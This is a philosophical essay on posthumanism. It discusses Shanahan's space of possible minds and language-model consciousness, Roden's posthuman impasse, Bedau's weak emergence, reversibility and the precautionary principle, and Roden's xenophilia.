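Talk of a range of minds wider than the human one goes back to the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who in 1984 proposed describing "the structure of the space of possible minds". *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) explains that Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and to study the mechanisms that would explain it. Both are needed because two systems can do the same thing by different means, as the addition example shows. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan (2018) includes in this space the minds of animals and aliens,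 minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build.

Shanahan had already mapped the space in 2016 along two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick is lowest on both. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) gives the name "void of inscrutability" to the region for beings that are highly conscious but not at all like humans, and says that it is empty. He asks readers to imagine something whose behaviour is as complex as a whole human society's but which nobody can understand or interact with. Following Wittgenstein, he argues that the word "conscious" gets its meaning from how people live with one another and with animals, and that it doesn't apply to something so remote from that life. He therefore rejects the suggestion that such a thing might be conscious in a way hidden from us.

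Shanahan's claim resembles Charybdis's position in Roden's dialogue, that nothing can be an agent unless someone could recognise it as one, but Shanahan's claim is only about consciousness. He allows that the inscrutable thing might be far more complex than a brick, so it could still have functional autonomy.

Shanahan's view has trouble with changes in what people can understand. If biologists had found octopuses inscrutable until they learned how to study them, nobody would say that the animals became conscious when the biologists succeeded. Shanahan could reserve the void for things that nobody could ever come to understand, but then no one could tell whether a particular puzzling thing belongs there, and his map would give little help with an actual posthuman.

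Shanahan places language models at the edge of the void. They are very human-like in their use of language, but otherwise he thinks them stranger than a bee or an octopus, which at least have bodies and share our ancestry. He looks at what consciousness could even mean for them in two respects:

- **Time.** A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, with a separate computation for each. Someone could stop it between two tokens for a year without affecting the result, whereas nobody can pause a child who is catching a ball. This might suggest a series of isolated moments, but the model also uses the earlier conversation at every step, so nothing in its design rules out something like Husserl's retention.
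- **The self.** When a model writes "I", the word could refer to the trained model, to the program running in a data centre, or to a single conversation. Thousands of conversations can run at once without access to one another. A user can also copy a conversation, edit it, or return to an earlier point and continue differently.

Shanahan does not think a hidden fact determines which "I" is correct or what the model's experience is like. He offers his descriptions as a kind of poetry that might help people decide how to talk about such systems. This will not satisfy a reader who thinks that a being either suffers or doesn't, whatever anyone says about it.

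His description also fits an early chatbot better than a current system. He deliberately leaves out tools, extended reasoning and memory that carries over between conversations, all of which are now common. Memory gives a system more continuity than he describes, though someone could still copy or edit the system.

### A sample made up of relatives

Ball (2026), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, argues that to imagine other minds we have to stop using the human mind as the standard, and he looks for minds even in plants and bacteria. But every available example has some connection to humans. Octopuses, plants and bacteria share our evolutionary history, and language models learned from human records. AI systems also still depend on human industry, so none of them is a posthuman in Roden's sense.

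Statisticians have a formula for the effect of such connections on an average. If any two members of a sample of n have a correlation of ρ, the sample gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent cases:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 cases with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives about 1.98, and adding more cases would never raise the result above 2. Nobody has measured such a correlation for minds, but the formula shows why testing another hundred language models trained on much the same text would add little to what people know about minds in general.

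A biased sample can still refute general claims, because one exception is enough. The octopus shows that a clever animal need not have a brain that closely controls its limbs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that a system can explain a method correctly without using it. Minds with a common origin should be more alike than minds without one, so differences between them are more striking, and similarities are weaker evidence of what all minds share. If every known mind seeks food or power, or groups dogs with wolves, the cause may be a shared history rather than something true of all minds.

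A network trained only on data that people did not select, such as recordings of earthquakes, would be a somewhat more independent case, though people would still have chosen its design and what it was trained to predict. Life with a separate origin on another planet would be better evidence than octopuses or language models, but nobody has found any.

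## Whether posthumans can be judged before they exist

Nobody has met a posthuman, but people are already developing technologies that might produce one. Roden thinks this puts them in an ethical bind he calls "the posthuman impasse". They seem obliged to work out how good or bad it would be to help create posthumans, because some posthuman futures might be wonderful and others might quickly kill every human. But if posthumans were different enough from us, a fair assessment might be impossible. People could instead ignore posthumans and consider only how technology affects humans and their slightly enhanced descendants, but Roden calls this irresponsible.

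Posthumans would be hard to assess partly because familiar ethical theories judge lives by features that posthumans might lack. Liberals such as the philosopher John Rawls, for example, value the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. A swarm whose experiences belonged to no one in particular might be unable to see itself as having a life that could go well or badly. Stross's Economics 2.0 seems obviously dreadful, but Roden points out that a novelist can simply decide that it is. People who met a real posthuman economy would have to find out whether it was dreadful. Roden adds that we can't assume a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than one of humans without posthumans.

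People can assess part of a posthuman future even if they can't assess the posthumans, so the problem is less severe than it seems. Someone living on one of the planets that Economics 2.0 pulverises could object without any opinion about what the software traders' existence is like. She would know that something had been lost, though not whether some unknown good outweighed the loss.

### Features that show only afterwards

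Roden argues that people may be able to assess posthumans once they exist. Many technologies with little in common might cause a disconnection, the event in which part of the human world becomes independent of the rest. Only a working model can prove for certain that a technology is feasible, so people may not learn which technology could cause a disconnection until one is about to begin. Roden concludes that a disconnection would probably be diachronically emergent, meaning that it would result from a process that takes time, and that nobody could infer it from the starting state without letting the process run. Its morally important features would be unpredictable until it happened.

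Roden takes the term "diachronic emergence" from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose *Computational and conceptual emergence* (2008) distinguishes it from synchronic emergence, in which a property exists at the same time as the parts it depends on. Roden stresses that each kind of event can be diachronically emergent only once, because after people have seen what a process leads to, they can predict the same result from the same causes.

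Roden cites Mark Bedau for the claim that the process has to run its course. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau 1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if someone could derive it from outside conditions and the rules governing the system's parts, but "only by simulation", that is, by working through the steps. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time is a kind of simulation, but the total is not weakly emergent because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives it directly. A weakly emergent state has no such formula, so even a perfect calculator would have to go through the steps.

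Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead, and one rule determines every change:

- a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive;
- a living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, grows irregularly and sends smaller patterns gliding across the grid. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

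Bedau's definition supports Roden less than it seems to. Bedau says explicitly that weak emergence doesn't depend on how much people know. A state is weakly emergent only if every possible derivation of it is a simulation. Roden's evidence is that people don't yet know which technologies will work, but they might find out without running a simulation. He would need a further reason to think that the moral character of posthumans can be derived only by simulation.

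Weak emergence also allows discovery by simulation, which lies between predicting something and making it. Bedau points out that a weakly emergent state is perfectly predictable in principle, since anyone who knows the rules and the outside conditions can simulate the system and see what happens. People can also learn general laws this way. By running the Game of Life from many random starting patterns, they can measure how often a gliding pattern soon appears, although they usually can't tell in advance whether a particular start will produce one.

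Another of Bedau's examples is closer to posthumans. Norman Packard designed a simulated world in which creatures search for food using inherited strategies, and Bedau and his colleagues gave each creature a mutation rate that could itself evolve. They suspected that mutation rates were evolving to balance keeping good strategies against trying new ones. If so, creatures that suddenly lost all their useful strategies should evolve higher mutation rates for a while. In one run, the researchers scrambled every creature's strategy at step 333,333. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell back once the creatures had recovered. The researchers could not have derived the details without a simulation, but they correctly predicted the general direction.

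Simulations might teach people some things about posthumans before they exist, such as whether self-copying machines in an economy tend to leave any resources for others. Baker, in *Emergence and Simulation*, asks whether anyone can draw a clear boundary between simulation and other ways of deriving a result. If the boundary is vague, unpredictability comes in degrees, and a rough model that skips most of the simulation's steps might still give some warning.

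Simulation has limits too. Nobody knows the rules or starting conditions for a posthuman society, which would depend on inventions nobody has made. Even with complete rules, some questions can't be answered by any general method. Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Conway proved that patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so no procedure can tell, for every pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Similarly, a simulated society that stayed peaceful for a million steps might not remain so.

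Humphreys also recognises conceptual emergence, in which people need new concepts to describe what has appeared. This may be the more serious problem for ethics. A simulation might reproduce every signal that posthumans exchanged without letting observers tell which signals mattered to the posthumans. If the simulation were detailed enough to include minds, running it might create posthumans before people could assess whether to create them.

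### From wanting to know to making one

Roden's argument continues in three steps:

1. People have a moral interest in assessing posthumans.
2. They may be able to do this only after a disconnection.
3. So they have an interest in making posthumans, or becoming posthuman themselves.

Roden qualifies the conclusion, saying that the interest in becoming posthuman applies where this would probably make posthumans easier to understand. He had elsewhere treated it as an open question whether a theoretical interest in posthumanity entails a practical interest in creating it. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. David Roden*, a profile on the futurist organisation's website, lists this among his research questions.

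A duty to assess posthumans does not entail a duty to create them without further premises. People want to assess posthumans mainly to help bring about good ones and avoid bad ones. If they can assess a posthuman only by creating it, the assessment comes too late to guide the decision to create it. An engineer has a duty to find out whether a bridge is safe before opening it, but that duty gives her no reason to send traffic across it untested to see if it falls. She can also meet her duty by keeping the bridge closed.

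Humphreys allows that a type of event can be predicted once it has occurred, so one disconnection could still help people predict later ones. But different kinds of posthuman might have little in common, so someone who had watched a synthetic organism leave human society might learn almost nothing about uploaded minds.

The argument is much stronger if people can undo a bad result. Suppose an experiment has an equal chance of producing a good worth 100 or a harm of 100. If the harm is permanent, the expected value of trying is:

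½ × 100 + ½ × (−100) = 0

If people can reverse a bad result, so that the whole failed attempt costs them only 10, it is:

½ × 100 + ½ × (−10) = 45

The odds of a good result are the same in both cases, so the 45 comes entirely from being able to act on what the experiment reveals. If reversal works only with probability q, the value falls to 45q, so a method that fails half the time is worth 22.5. Reversibility also lowers the chance of a good result needed to make a trial worthwhile, from above one half for a permanent trial to above 1/11, or about 9 per cent, for a fully reversible one.

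If a simulation always revealed the result in advance, people would go ahead only when the result was good. The expected value would then be 50 minus the value lost by running the simulation, which is better than the reversible trial if that loss is less than 5.

These sums assume that people can give posthuman outcomes a probability and a value on a common scale, which Roden doubts. They are most useful for showing what a cautious experimenter would need, including a trial that can be reversed. A disconnection would be especially hard to reverse, since posthumans would by definition be able to live without the people who wanted to recall them. They might also have lives worth protecting, in which case shutting them down would be a serious wrong. The best time to experiment is therefore before disconnection, while a machine or organism still depends on human help, though its behaviour might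 change once it no longer needed that help.

### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a similar problem for individuals in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines someone who has one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires say that they love it and that no human could understand what it is like. The person can't imagine the new life well enough to say how much she would value it, and becoming a vampire might change what she values. If she relies on her present preferences, she may ignore the ones she would have as a vampire. Her friends' enthusiasm may only reflect preferences they gained by becoming vampires.

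Paul thinks many ordinary choices share this structure, including whether to have a first child. She suggests that people can make such choices rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like, even if it turns out to be unpleasant. Roden's interest in making or becoming posthumans is similar, because it also gives discovery a value of its own.

But the prospective vampire has friends who have already become vampires, and the prospective parent can talk to millions of parents, whereas the first posthuman would have no predecessors. Wanting to know what something is like may be a good reason to take a risk with one's own life, but it is a poor reason to take one with everybody else's. Anyone who made posthumans capable of living outside human society might expose billions of people to the result, even though most of them had no wish to find out.

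A volunteer who became posthuman and later changed back might also be unable to report what she had learned. If she had thought in ways that no human brain supports, she might lose her understanding when she changed back and remember only that the experience had seemed important. A reversible trial would then protect her from a bad outcome, but people would learn little from it about what a good outcome is like.

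### The precautionary principle

Some critics would say that people should not create posthumans until someone has shown that it is safe. They could appeal to the precautionary principle, which puts a heavier burden of proof on those who defend a possibly very harmful activity than on those who oppose it. If disconnection is diachronically emergent, nobody can meet that burden in advance, and Roden accepts that the principle would then seem to make his proposal wrong.

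Roden answers by distinguishing a strict version of the principle from a moderate one. The strict version forbids any technology whose long-term effects are at all uncertain. Following Buchanan, he argues that this version defeats itself, because giving up a technology also has uncertain long-term effects. People depend on their technical systems, so abandoning those systems might be as disastrous as developing them further.

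The moderate version requires reasonable evidence of possible harm before anyone takes precautions. People would flag dangerous lines of research, but Roden thinks the evidence would not exist until technical change was close to causing a disconnection. He gives the example of George Boole and Gottlob Frege, whose nineteenth-century work on formal logic was later used in programming languages. No forecaster of the time could have predicted that work's effect on industry. He concludes that people must put themselves in a position to recognise the danger, and that trying to create posthumans is compatible with a reasonable form of the principle.

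The objection to the strict version succeeds, but the conclusion about the moderate version is weaker than it sounds, because the fact that a rule does not forbid something is no reason to do it. If evidence appears when a technology is about to cause a disconnection, people need to get close enough to see the evidence and still be able to stop. This supports careful research and monitoring, but not completing the disconnection.

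A version of the principle between these two would forbid only irreversible steps that might plausibly cause a catastrophe. It would not defeat itself as the strict version does, because people can usually restart paused research but may be unable to recall self-sustaining machines. Pausing can also do permanent harm, for instance if people die of a disease that the research would have cured, so the rule would still require judgement.

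### A process nobody steers

Roden's more general reason for doubting that precautions would work is that nobody controls technology as a whole. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his *Posthuman Life* describes modern technology as self-augmenting, because each new technique tends to speed up the development of others, often in unrelated fields. Progress comes from many small causes, and nobody can see where they lead. The reviewer remarks that we may not realise we are crossing a bridge until we look back, and that the alternative, stopping all technical progress, is unrealistic and probably undesirable.

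Techniques also outlive the purposes their inventors had for them. In his 2025 chapter for Schussler's collection, Roden gives the example of the interferometer, an instrument that compares waves of light. Physicists used it to look for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, and engineers later built it into aircraft and rocket guidance systems. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that technologies function only in concrete, practical contexts. Roden replies that a technique can always move to another context and acquire a new use there. Both could be right, since every use of an interferometer has a context, but the instrument itself doesn't determine what those contexts will be.

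People can control parts of a process even when nobody controls the whole. Nobody directed the development of industrial chemistry, yet governments agreed to phase out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They acted after the chemicals were in wide use, and they succeeded partly because the damage was slow and substitutes existed. A disconnection might allow less time to respond.

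Roden's view of technology is also a problem for his own proposal. If people can't control technology well enough to avoid bad posthumans, they probably can't control it well enough to produce good ones or run a reversible trial. An interest in making posthumans would then be as hard to act on as an interest in preventing them.

Roden advises agents to stay adaptable in order to survive, and this advice applies equally to a person, a criminal gang and a self-copying machine. He compares an agent with fixed purposes to a statistical model fitted so closely to past data that it fails when conditions change. Technologies that let agents acquire new abilities and purposes, such as brain–computer interfaces, would therefore help them survive in an unstable world. He denies that such technologies would make anyone better or happier, since posthumanism "has no metric for welfare or flourishing".

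### A desire for otherness without content

When *Posthuman Life* appeared, its publisher said that speculative posthumanism "can support an ethics that meets the challenge" of new technology. Roden has since moved away from that ambition. In a 2020 interview with Bogna Konior in the journal Oraxiom, he called it "just wrong-headed" to look to posthumanism for ethical guidance. He said posthumanism can help people identify where new bodies and relationships may appear, but not decide which of them to welcome. His example was a gentle path to extinction for humans or for all sentient beings. Posthumanism lets people consider this as an ethical option, but it doesn't imply that the option is right or wrong.

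The change followed from Roden's method of describing posthumans only by how inaccessible they are, which is the subject of his *Subtractive-Catastrophic Xenophilia* (2019). In 2025 he still held that people can evaluate posthumans only by making or becoming them. He thought the idea of a posthuman too general to support an ethics, because such a being might torture copies of our minds forever or do something as harmless as a fish pedicure. But he also asked why people would take up posthumanist philosophy if they did not desire an encounter with posthumans. He reasoned that since nobody knows what posthumans would be like, a desire to become one can't be a desire for anything specific. It can only be an urge to become other by altering the body, which he calls xenophilia, or love of the alien.

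This separates Roden from the philosopher Stefan Sorgner, whose work on Nietzsche Roden takes as a starting point. Sorgner says that people who want power have an interest in enhancing themselves. A xenophile in Roden's sense does not seek more power and might lose abilities, or even the self that had the desire. Roden calls xenophilia "counter-ethical" and says that nothing can satisfy it. He also thinks it is less a feature of individual psychology than a drive within modern technology, which carries people along whether they accept it or not.

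Roden has no theory of posthumans to offer, so he turns to fiction and art. In *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016), he argued that weird fiction suits the subject because its horrors are both impossible to grasp and uncomfortably close. He later introduced the biomorph, an imagined or schematic body with unspecified powers, which takes the place of a theory of what bodies must be like. His examples include J. G. Ballard's novel *Crash*, whose characters find car crashes erotic, and the performances of Stelarc and Orlan, artists who alter their own bodies. Konior suggested Paul Di Filippo's novel *A Mouthful of Tongues*, in which a woman fuses with a shape-changing creature, and Roden agreed that it fits. He has also written a novella, *Snuff Memories*, about a war fought through time.

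Such works can make readers notice that they take some feature of the body for granted, but they can't show that a posthuman with a different body is possible, or what its life would be worth. The artist decides what happens in them, just as Stross chose to make Economics 2.0 dreadful.

Xenophilia, the desire for otherness as such, offers almost none of the guidance on how to act that an ethical theory normally provides. Every sufficiently radical change makes a person other, so xenophilia gives her no reason to prefer one such change to another, or any of them to death. Roden more or less accepts this, writing that the biomorph may prompt people to embrace their own death. Paul's chooser is in a better position, because she can want to discover a new life and still refuse if the discovery would hurt her children.

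It is also unclear how technology could contain such a drive. Roden says that techniques spread without purpose. If so, calling their spread a desire for otherness is a metaphor, and it doesn't explain why people are attracted to the posthuman. Curiosity, ambition and fear of death would explain much of the attraction, and people can examine and criticise those motives.

Other posthumanists want to keep more of ethics. Braidotti appeals to the interests of nonhuman beings and their capacity to be hurt. Roden considers this sentimental, since nobody knows whether posthumans would have either. Katerina Kolozova argues that pain, which people feel before they can put it into words, could be the basis of a politics that includes other species. Roden replied in the interview that pain may be necessary for such a politics but is not sufficient, because an experience that breaks down someone's ordinary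 world can lead to violence as easily as to sympathy.

Pain doesn't determine how people will respond to it, but the view that suffering is bad does not depend on knowing that posthumans would suffer. It implies only that if posthumans could suffer, their makers would have a reason not to hurt them, and people can accept this before any posthuman exists. They can also decide in advance to look for signs of suffering and to treat uncertain cases with care. These precautions would not cover a posthuman that felt nothing or one whose suffering no human could detect.
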